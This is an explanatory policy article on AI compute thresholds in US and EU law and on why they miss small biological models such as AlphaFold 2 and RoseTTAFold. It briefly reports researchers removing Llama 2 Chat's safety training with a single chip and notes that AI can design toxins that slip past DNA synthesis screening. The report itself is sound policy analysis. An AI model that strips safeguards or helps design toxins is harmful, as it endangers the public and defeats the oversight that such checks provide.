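# What Advocates of Compute Governance Concede About Small Biological AI Models

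## How compute thresholds work and which models they are meant to catch

Compute governance means overseeing or steering the development of artificial intelligence through computing hardware or measurements of its use. One of its tools is the compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which an AI model's developer takes on legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union and three US states have written such thresholds into law, and a US presidential order contained one from 2023 to 2025. All of them are aimed mainly at the very large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Leading advocates of the approach accepted in 2024 that it can miss smaller, specialised models, especially in biology. How much that matters depends on what a threshold measures and what it was designed to do.

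### Counting operations

A developer trains an AI model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform during this process. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. This total is different from the speed of a chip, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

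*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. Nvidia rates its A100, a data-centre chip, at 312 trillion operations per second for the kind of arithmetic common in AI training. One A100 running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 x 10^20 operations. The threshold in the US laws, 10^26, is roughly 530,000 times as much, and would take about 10,000 such chips a year to reach. Real training runs need more chips or more time, since chips seldom sustain their rated speed.

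There is some dispute about which operations to count. After a long first training run, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on narrower data and train it further on human feedback. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such later steps can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They would still count only pre-training, because the known relationship between compute and performance applies to pre-training, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to total compute when they wrote. Downstream firms also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a regulator would have to keep re-measuring. Legislators mostly chose to count the later steps too, as both the EU and the state laws do.

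### From compute to risk

Regulators use compute as a proxy for risk because more compute tends to lower a model's error, lower error tends to go with higher capability, and higher capability tends to bring higher risk. The risk rises partly because people can misuse a more capable model for worse things and partly because they rely on it more.

The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and error. Researchers measure error as "loss", which is how far a model's predictions are from the correct answers, preferably on data the model did not see in training. Loss falls quite smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together, and the measured relationships are called scaling laws. These laws hold for a given way of building models, though, and the methods improve. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms for language models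 have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to increasingly capable models over time.

Capability does not track error as neatly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance then jumped well above chance at around 2 x 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may well be right, but regulators often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further.

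How much risk a capability creates depends on many factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number, skill and willingness of potential misusers, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well a society's institutions can absorb an attack or an accident. They call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of the three correlations linking compute to risk is perfect. As a hypothetical example, if each correlation were 0.8 in a simple linear chain with no other connection between the ends, compute would correlate with risk at only about 0.5.

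The evidence for the chain also comes from general-purpose models, mainly language models. Heim and Koessler say the case for a threshold in narrower fields depends first on whether scaling laws apply there.

### Why regulators chose compute anyway

Training compute is a crude measure, but it can still be the most useful one when better measures come too late or cost too much. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has every reason to do so carefully when the run will cost millions of dollars. A regulator can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the finished parameters against theft. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists, and a count of its users has to wait until after release.

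Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or code. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by researchers from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, bases its wider case for compute governance on such physical facts. Training at the frontier often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre, and a few companies control key steps in making those chips. Unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy, a chip is in one place at a time, and its owner can stop others from using it.

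A developer who trains with less compute to stay under the threshold will also get a weaker model if the methods are the same, whereas a developer may be able to lower a benchmark score without losing anything of value.

Finally, training with more compute costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. Their estimate makes an optimistic assumption about chip rental and excludes staff and earlier experiments. Thresholds this high don't affect university groups or most start-ups. This protection is temporary, because the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has been doubling about every two years.

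### A filter in front of the tests

Heim and Koessler draw a limited conclusion from all this. In their scheme a compute threshold is an initial filter, a cheap first test that selects models for closer examination without deciding what safeguards they need. It works in two stages:

1. A model crosses the compute threshold, or its developer expects that it will. The developer must notify the regulator, evaluate what the model can do and assess the risks. The law may also demand a few precautions straight away, such as strong security for the parameters.
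2. The results of the evaluations then decide most of the safeguards. A model that reaches some dangerous level of capability needs stricter measures, and the developer of a model that proves harmless may drop the early precautions.

The order follows the principle that a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible duties, while burdensome or final ones should wait for a better measure. Regulators in other fields work the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act classifies online platforms as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler also do not want most AI law to depend on compute. Rules on hiring discrimination, copyright and liability for harm would apply regardless of a model's size.

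When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier state bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, he asked whether the law should look at the cost and size of training or at a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon afterwards, argues against dropping the threshold and testing every model, because evaluations for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive. It says that requiring them for every new model would fall hardest on start-ups and would mean thousands of tests on models that nobody expects to be dangerous. The article grants that testing everything might catch some dangerous models that a threshold misses, but judges the burden too great.

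That trade is reasonable as long as dangerous capabilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, as its defenders expected of language models. However, the second stage can correct the filter only when it stops a harmless model. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold never reaches that stage, because the scheme doesn't require anyone to examine it.

### The thresholds in law

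Where a regulator sets the threshold depends on whether it wants to cover existing models. Heim and Koessler put the training compute of the most advanced models in mid-2024 at between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The United States set its threshold at the top of that range, which would cover only the next generation of models, whose abilities were still unknown. The EU chose the bottom of the range, which would also cover the most advanced existing models.

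President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above either threshold had to report to the government their training plans, how they protected the models' parameters, and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require red-teaming, although a company with no results to report would have looked careless. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

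The EU's AI Act of 2024, which is still in force, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can try to show that a model above the line poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below it on other grounds, such as its data or number of users. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

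US states have taken up the compute threshold that the federal government dropped. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same threshold. All three put the heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that sets out which capabilities they would treat as potentially catastrophic, how they test for them and what they do if they find them. This is close to the two-stage scheme, except that the developer writes the second stage.

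The three laws are at different points in December 2026:

- **California:** SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).
- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened registration for large developers in November, and its attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports.
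- **Illinois:** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it too takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from that date. Their duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later.

*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell, counts only a handful of models above the state compute threshold so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model in the state's law so that it continues to track the frontier. The state's legislators also wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,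 may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### General-purpose and biological models

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, for example, writes computer code, summarises contracts and answers questions about chemistry. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological material. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins but cannot do unrelated tasks such as summarising contracts.

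The laws now in force are written for general-purpose models. The three state laws cover only a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, be "designed for generality of output" and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. On a plain reading, they would not cover AlphaFold 2, however much compute went into it. The EU's threshold also applies only to general-purpose models. Under the working test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions, but a specialised predictor of protein structures has neither these outputs nor the range of abilities that the test is meant to identify.

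## What the advocates concede and on what grounds

Sastry and colleagues, leading advocates of compute governance, described this gap in February 2024, before the EU or any US state had enacted a compute threshold. In a chapter on the risks and limits of their approach, they point out that a specialised model with good training data needs far less computation than a general-purpose model to excel at one task. Their example is AlphaFold 2, which reached a level they call superhuman with fewer than 10^23 training operations. They put GPT-4 at about 2 x 10^25, more than 200 times as much.

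The advocates write that "if such low-compute models could cause significant harm", compute governance might fail to work against them or might interfere with harmless activity. They think the approach fits best where the danger comes from a few general models that take enormous amounts of computation, and that low-compute models will require other policies. Their report has 19 authors, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and according to its title page they do not all endorse every claim, so it would be wrong to quote the passage as the view of any one of them.

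Lennart Heim, one of the report's lead authors, made the same admission in two further publications. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which Heim wrote with Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Winter, says, "Not all risks come from large models." Besides AlphaFold, it cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers repurposed it. That case concerns chemical designs on a computer, so it supports the worry about biology only by analogy. The article adds that small general-purpose models may also come to pose significant risks.

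The second publication is the paper by Heim and Koessler. Heim published a first version alone in April 2024, writing that compute thresholds "are not intended to address all risks" and that threats from biological models may need other forms of regulation. The summary of the August revision concedes that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and adds that other regulation partly addresses them. In a table comparing ways to identify risky models, the revision lowers the rating for the correlation between training compute and risk from "medium to high" to "medium". The recommendation stayed the same, and the revision still calls compute thresholds the best tool currently available for a first selection.

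In 2024, Halstead argued more broadly in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that policies designed for chatbots may do little about biological models. Halstead wrote in a personal capacity on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research institute where Heim also worked. Because Heim helped write the other three texts, their agreement is weak evidence by itself, and the case depends on the reasons they give.

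### Why compute misses these models

One reason is that training compute may be a poor guide to how dangerous a narrow model is, so a regulator who knew the compute of every biological model might still pick out the wrong ones. Halstead writes that compute strongly predicts capability, and so risk, for chatbots, but that whether it does for biological models is an open question because they differ so much from one another. Some predict protein structures, others design new proteins, and a few can do a wide range of biological tasks. Two models with the same training compute may therefore do quite different things, only one of which could help an attacker. Capability also depends heavily on data. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out that biological data are expensive to produce and often proprietary, and they expect biological models to improve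 more irregularly than other kinds of AI.

The hardware used to train small models is also hard to govern. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) examines RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-structure model with 130 million parameters. Its developers trained it for four weeks on eight V100 chips, an older Nvidia data-centre model. By a conservative estimate, this took at most 3.7 x 10^20 operations, about 270 times less than the threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order, which is itself lower than the order's general threshold. Eight chips are also less conspicuous than a data centre with thousands of them. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance could not reliably reach the machines needed to train such a model or to run a few copies of it.

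Advocates of compute governance do not want it to cover small models. The first of their five safeguards against its abuse is to exclude small-scale computing, which protects privacy and limits regulators' power over a resource that everyone uses. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. One of the main attractions of compute governance is that overseeing so few chips leaves nearly all other computing untouched. Governments would lose that advantage if they tried to find every training run on the scale of RoseTTAFold, because they would have to monitor ordinary university and company machines.

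Compute is also harder to govern after training, because anyone who has a trained model can usually run it on much less hardware than it took to train. Sastry and colleagues note that useful protein predictions take only a handful of runs. Most leading biological models also have open weights, meaning that their developers have published the learned parameters and anyone can run or alter the models. Halstead attributes this partly to biomedicine's strong norms of open science. Users can generally remove such a model's safeguards easily and cheaply. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used a single graphics chip to undo most of the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, a general-purpose language model that Meta had released openly.

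Solving one of these difficulties could leave the others in place. If researchers established dependable scaling laws for some class of biological models, compute would better indicate how dangerous those models are, but the hardware needed to train them would be as common as before. To get around the hardware problem, a law could require developers to report their own training runs, as Biden's order did, although regulators would struggle to catch those who didn't report. Neither change would restore a developer's control over parameters that thousands of people had already downloaded.

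### How dangerous present biological models are

The gap matters only if a small biological model could do significant harm, and in 2024 the advocates had little evidence on this. Halstead thought most biological tools posed limited risk and some could pose major risks, but found no published risk assessment of current or future tools. Halstead also expected much of this work to stay unpublished or heavily redacted because it could help an attacker.

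Peppin and colleagues reviewed the public literature at the end of that year and concluded that these models posed no immediate threat but could cause harm in the future. They knew of no case of anyone misusing a biological AI model to cause real harm. The models also had clear weaknesses in legitimate work. For instance, AlphaFold's predicted structures were less useful for drug design than structures determined by experiment, and the models could not account for conditions such as temperature and acidity. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skills that software does not supply.

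This is reasonable evidence that the models of 2024 were hard to misuse, but some of it is indirect. Peppin and colleagues infer limits on harmful design from the models' shortcomings in pharmaceutical research, and the lack of known misuse is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could achieve. They themselves say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a more differentiated assessment in 2025, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026) summarises its findings by the complexity of what someone might want to design:

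- **Single molecules:** AI models can already design simple biomolecules with chosen properties. These could include toxins that get past synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA run on their orders.
- **Changes to existing pathogens:** Models can predict some individual traits of particular viruses. They cannot reliably predict how virulent or transmissible a pathogen will be, because this depends on many interacting factors and the necessary data do not exist.
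- **New viruses:** No available tool could design a working virus from scratch when the Academies reported.

The two assessments agree that these models could not design a new pandemic agent, and that building and testing anything in a laboratory remained a serious obstacle. They differ on toxins. Peppin and colleagues see only limited ability to propose new toxins or pathogens, while the Academies accept that the models can design toxins and consider production the main obstacle. On the Academies' account, the condition that Sastry and colleagues set is partly met, because small models can contribute to harm that may be serious but does not spread from person to person. The evidence did not show that they could contribute much to a pandemic.

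Both assessments describe the models of their time, and the obstacles they rely on could shrink. Moulange and colleagues argue that more accurate predictions reduce the time, resources and expertise that experimental testing takes. The Academies say that automated laboratories could become important if they removed much of the need for testing. Halstead judged in 2024 that novices were unlikely to use biological models successfully, but thought that general-purpose AI might one day choose and operate the right model for them. General-purpose models have since become much better at operating other software. A compute threshold would probably cover the general-purpose model but not the biological one. A regulator could still reduce the risk by requiring safeguards on the general-purpose model, though these would not affect an expert who can use the biological model directly.

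### The critics' conclusion and the advocates' reply

Some critics conclude that governments should not base AI regulation on compute thresholds at all. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the research lab Cohere For AI, argued this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker considers the link from compute to risk very uncertain and quick to change, and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

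Hooker is also last author on the review by Peppin and colleagues, which applies this criticism to biology. They call compute thresholds impractical for biological models because these models need so little compute. But if present biological models pose as little risk as they find, a general threshold that misses these models leaves little risk uncovered for now. The review is therefore a stronger argument against a special threshold for biology than against the thresholds for general-purpose models.

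The main objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article by Dean Ball in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is that AI developers already want to use compute more efficiently to cut costs, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Banks, by contrast, still want to grow even though they face stricter rules as they do. Ball cites a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

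Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two bad options. They can raise the threshold as the largest models grow, but then it would cover only a few big companies that already test their models. Smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities unregulated. Or regulators can leave the threshold where it is and regulate much of the industry. Ball would drop thresholds as a trigger for regulating models but could accept reporting duties for the very largest training runs.

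*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) provides more recent evidence on small general models. Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, collected test results for over 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size needed for a given average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated that ten V100 chips, the type that RoseTTAFold's developers used, would give an attacker enough computing power for a disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning or deepfake campaign with models of under 30 billion parameters.

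Puri grants that nobody has fully shown that models of this size could carry out the campaigns well. A small model can also require a lot of training compute if its developer trains it on a very large amount of data. Still, the results make it harder to assume that only very large models are dangerous. Puri does not think that regulators can solve the problem just by tightening compute limits. Ordinary work such as protein-structure prediction and call-centre transcription took more compute than the simulated attacks, so a limit low enough to stop the attacks would also disrupt legitimate users.

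Heim and Koessler reply that an initial filter for general-purpose models does not need to catch every dangerous model, because other rules have to deal with the risks the filter was not meant to cover. They acknowledge that a high threshold may miss some risky models, and accept this in order to concentrate on the few that are most likely to be dangerous.

Sastry and colleagues also answer the argument from efficiency. Reaching a given level of capability takes less compute each year, but the most advanced models take more, as long as extra compute keeps improving them. Governments can therefore still identify the most capable models by using a threshold that moves with the frontier. Studying those models also gives governments some warning of what models trained with less compute will be able to do later.

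This is a good answer to the charge that a threshold is useless because it misses models like AlphaFold 2. A rule can be worth having even if it covers only one source of danger. The answer is weaker where general-purpose models below the threshold can match those above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes one way this could happen. A user can improve a model's results by giving it more computation each time it answers, without adding to its training compute. The paper cites test results that kept improving as this computation grew by a factor of 10,000, though a model at the level of GPT-4 might gain little from a 100,000-fold increase. A threshold that also counted this computation would depend on how people use a model as well as on how its developer trained it.

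Heim and Koessler allowed for some improvement after training and suggested that regulators set the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer. They did not expect such improvements to make up for several generations of growth in training compute. If that expectation proves wrong, a tenfold buffer will be too small.

For biological models, the reply mostly leaves the problem for other rules to solve. The advance warning that Sastry and colleagues describe works only if a larger model that regulators already watch shows a capability first. A specialised biological model may be the first to have a capability and may never come near the threshold. Leaving such models to other rules makes sense only if those rules exist. Halstead found in 2024 that no US regulation required the developers of any biological tool to assess its risks. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order, which covered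 a few of these tools, is no longer in force.

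## Whether a lower threshold for biological models closes the gap

If biological models need less computation than chatbots, an obvious remedy is to give them a lower threshold. The United States tried this for about fifteen months. Executive Order 14110 set a limit of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general limit, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Sequence data are strings of letters that represent the building blocks of proteins, DNA and RNA. Both limits were provisional, since the order told the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with a fuller technical definition and keep it up to date.

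### Which models the 10^23 threshold covered

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024), a survey of nearly a hundred models by a research group that tracks AI training, found only one above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. It is a protein language model, which learns by predicting missing or next units in protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained it on 768 A100 chips between January and June 2023, using about 6 x 10^23 operations. More than a dozen other models came within a factor of ten of the threshold.

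The order probably never led to a report even on xTrimoPGLM-100B, because its developers were in China and had finished training it four months before Biden signed the order.

Later in 2024, Halstead listed three models above the threshold, adding ESM3 and Galactica. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and training its largest version took about 10^24 operations. Galactica is a language model trained mainly on text, but also on databases of proteins and genes. Epoch AI read the one-sentence rule differently and thought Galactica was probably exempt, because biological data was only a minority of what it was trained on.

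The word "primarily" also left a loophole. Developers typically train a model of 10^25 operations on about ten trillion tokens, the small units into which they divide their data. Public databases held around seven billion protein sequences at the time. If each sequence has 200 to 300 amino acids and each amino acid counts as one token, they total 1.4 to 2.1 trillion tokens, or at most about a fifth of the training data. A developer could therefore include every known protein sequence in the training data and avoid both limits, because the model would not be primarily biological and would use a tenth of the compute at which the general limit began. Epoch AI warned that such a model might still match or surpass the smaller, purely biological models that developers did have to report.

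A legislator could fix this by counting the absolute amount of biological data instead of its share of the total. The rule would still not cover AlphaFold 2, which was trained with too little compute to reach even the lower threshold for biological models.

More models would have crossed the threshold over time, though more slowly than Epoch AI's 2024 estimate suggested. That estimate was that the compute used for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. Epoch AI's later analysis separates protein language models from specialised models such as AlphaFold. It finds that growth at the frontier has slowed to about 3.7-fold a year for the language models since 2021 and 2.2-fold for the specialised ones since 2022. These rates are uncertain because only 163 of the 361 models in the dataset have compute estimates. The top protein language models also use about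 ten times as much compute as the top specialised models. A fixed threshold would therefore mostly cover large language models of proteins or genomes, and would reach tools like AlphaFold last.

### Whether capability rises with compute in biology

Heim and Koessler only briefly discuss special thresholds for single fields, and say they are uncertain whether one makes sense in biology. As they do for general-purpose models, they ask whether scaling laws hold in the field and whether the threshold would cover too many developers to be practical.

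The advocates are more doubtful about a compute threshold for specialised tools than for large models trained on many kinds of biological sequence. Data quality matters much more for a tool like AlphaFold 2 than for a general-purpose model, and there was little research on how such tools scale. They think a threshold could make sense for a model like ESM3, although there was just as little research on scaling for those models when they wrote.

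More evidence is now available, and how well compute indicates a biological model's capability seems to depend on the task. It looks most useful for models that design proteins. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (2025) presents ProGen3, a family of such models, and scaling laws that its developers used to build a version with 46 billion parameters. They also made some of the designed proteins in the laboratory and found that the larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of protein families than the smaller ones did. Further training on laboratory measurements also improved the larger models more.

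Genome models also tend to improve with size, but with many exceptions. *The DNA dialect* (2026), a review of these models, cites several studies in which larger ones did better, and notes that some of the improvement may come from their reading longer stretches of DNA at once. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) compared 40 genome models on 100 tasks. They left each model unchanged, fed its internal representation of a DNA sequence into a simple classifier and scored the result. The rank correlation between size and average score was 0.57, where 1 means that a larger model always did better and 0 that size made no difference. For tasks involving viruses it was 0.44.

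Larger models do tend to score higher, but a regulator who relied on size would make many mistakes. Ledneva and colleagues found 25 cases in which a model beat another at least five times its size. In one, a model with 86 million parameters outscored one with 537 million by 0.11 on a scale from -1 to 1. The average gap between models above a billion parameters and those below 200 million was smaller, at 0.075. *GENEB* compares models by parameter count rather than compute. A small model trained for a long time can use more compute than a large one trained briefly, so the correlation between compute and performance could be stronger or weaker.

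Larger protein models eventually do worse at fitness prediction, which means estimating how well a protein still works after a mutation. Researchers use it to study disease, design proteins and monitor viruses. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that performance peaks at a moderate size in several families of models. In the ESM2 family, the versions with 650 million and 3 billion parameters beat the one with 15 billion. In ProGen3, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions beat those with 10 and 46 billion, even though the largest was better at generating proteins.

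The reason is how these models score a mutation. They compare the probability of the mutated sequence with that of the natural one, and larger models tend to assign the natural sequence a higher probability. Nearly every mutation looks harmless in a very small model and harmful in a model past a certain size, so in both cases the scores don't help distinguish harmful mutations from harmless ones. For PTEN, a much-studied human protein, the predictions of an ESM2 model with 150 million parameters had a correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects of mutations on cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest and largest ESM2 models, which have 8 million and 15 billion parameters.

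Hou and colleagues report the same decline for xTrimoPGLM, the family that includes the one model Epoch AI found above the order's threshold. The version with 3 billion parameters predicts fitness better than the version with 100 billion. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so if the developers trained both on the same amount of data, the smaller one would have needed about 2 x 10^22 operations. The threshold would then have covered only the version that is worse at this task. Hou and colleagues add that scaling does help with predicting missing amino acids and modelling protein structures, so the decline does not apply to every task.

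Better data may do more for fitness prediction than a larger model. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested 14 versions of one small model, each trained on a yearly snapshot of a public protein database from 2011 to 2024. More data did not reliably improve performance, which fell between the 2018 and 2021 versions even though the database had gained about a billion sequences. The best version reached an average correlation of 0.38 with laboratory results. When Spinner and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on a tenth of the laboratory measurements, the correlation rose to 0.52. Some of that gain may be spurious, because mutations at the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and the test data. But more measurements also helped in stricter tests that kept the positions in the two sets separate.

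The blogger arogozhnikov (2026) summarises a similar finding by the researcher Pascal Notin. The leading methods for fitness prediction combine a protein's three-dimensional structure with comparisons to related proteins, and even simple methods of this kind outperform models with billions of parameters. Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion parameters, ranks near the bottom.

Developers are also finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Eris (2026), an independent researcher, built a protein model called Proust that almost matches the 650-million-parameter ESM2 at fitness prediction with 62 times fewer training operations. If the same reduction were possible at the threshold, which nobody has shown, a model trained with 1.6 x 10^21 operations could do what used to take 10^23. The reductions for genome models look smaller so far. According to *dnaHNet* (2026), the design behind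 Evo 2 would need 3.75 times as much compute as a newer design to predict DNA sequences equally well, and the gap widens as models grow.

In a 2026 survey of 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, Epoch AI, a group best known for tracking compute, concludes that progress seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for the capabilities relevant to misuse. This conclusion is a judgement, since the survey has compute estimates for only a small subset of the models. Those estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, or from roughly a day on a single chip to a small fraction of a frontier language model's training. Developers can count their own operations, but the models are built in so many different ways that outsiders find their compute hard to estimate. This makes compute less attractive as a measure.

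None of these studies measures how much a model would help an attacker. They give some support to Heim and Koessler's guess that a threshold could work for large sequence models, at least those that design proteins. There is still little reason to think a threshold would work for specialised tools.

### How many developers a threshold would cover

At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run that just reaches the order's biological threshold of 10^23 costs about $70,000. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, a run of 10^24 operations costs in the high millions of dollars, around ten times what Heim and Koessler's price implies. At that rate, a run of 10^23 would still cost less than a million dollars, which many companies and some university groups could pay.

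Lowering the threshold to cover more of the models that worry people makes the problem much worse:

| Threshold (operations) | Computing cost at Heim and Koessler's price | Models at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $70,000 | xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 |
| 10^22 | $7,000 | also ESM2-15B, ProtBERT, Nucleotide Transformer |
| 10^20 | $70 | also RoseTTAFold, if its training took the estimated maximum |

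A threshold low enough to cover RoseTTAFold would apply to training runs that cost less than a textbook or, at Epoch AI's price, less than a laptop. It would cover a large part of academic computational biology, most of which is harmless. A threshold of 10^23 operations imposes little burden only because it excludes nearly all biological models.

A given model also becomes cheaper to train over time. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 cloud prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. The Protein Data Bank, the collection of experimentally determined structures it was trained on, cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. This difference may explain why controls on biological data attract more interest than controls on compute, but it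 doesn't show which of the two limits future models. The Protein Data Bank is free to use, so the cost of building it no longer limits developers. Righetti and colleagues think that data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful capabilities, and that the strength of the bottleneck probably varies between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict.

Skilled labour is not much of a barrier either. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. Many developers do not start from scratch. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, 58 of them based on ESM-2. A threshold that counted only the new training would miss nearly all of these. If the original training counted too, the threshold would cover every laboratory that adapted a large model.

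The number of developers matters less for a reporting duty than for hardware controls. Hardware controls cannot practically reach a $70,000 training run, but a duty to report can bind a small laboratory as easily as a large company. A regulator could partly check compliance, because most known developers are universities that publish their work. Epoch AI assembled its survey from published papers and has little insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use, so a reporting duty would add the most information there. Halstead also warns that developers, who are spread over many countries, might move to avoid regulation.

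The content of the reports is a further difficulty. The executive order required companies to report how they protected their models' parameters, which means little for a model that anyone can download. It also required the results of red-teaming. Halstead points out that testing a chatbot mostly means checking whether it passes on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, whereas testing a biological tool could create new dangerous knowledge, and checking the result might take hazardous experiments. The filter that Heim and Koessler describe relies on a second stage of evaluation, which is itself risky in biology.

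Reports would at least show a government which developers take precautions, and few seem to. Epoch AI's 2026 survey found documented safeguards in 3.2% of models, and over half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models such as GPT-5.2. Among the other biological models, 1.4% had documented safeguards. Of all the models, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release. Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) similarly found safeguards in fewer than 3% of some 360 models in an earlier Epoch AI dataset, though more often in the most capable ones. Many of these models may need no safeguards, and a compute threshold would do little to identify the ones that do.

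### What the law covers in December 2026

The biological threshold lapsed with the executive order, and no federal law has replaced it. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have only a general threshold. ESM3's training compute is about a hundredth of that threshold, and the model probably wouldn't meet the laws' definition of a foundation model anyway.

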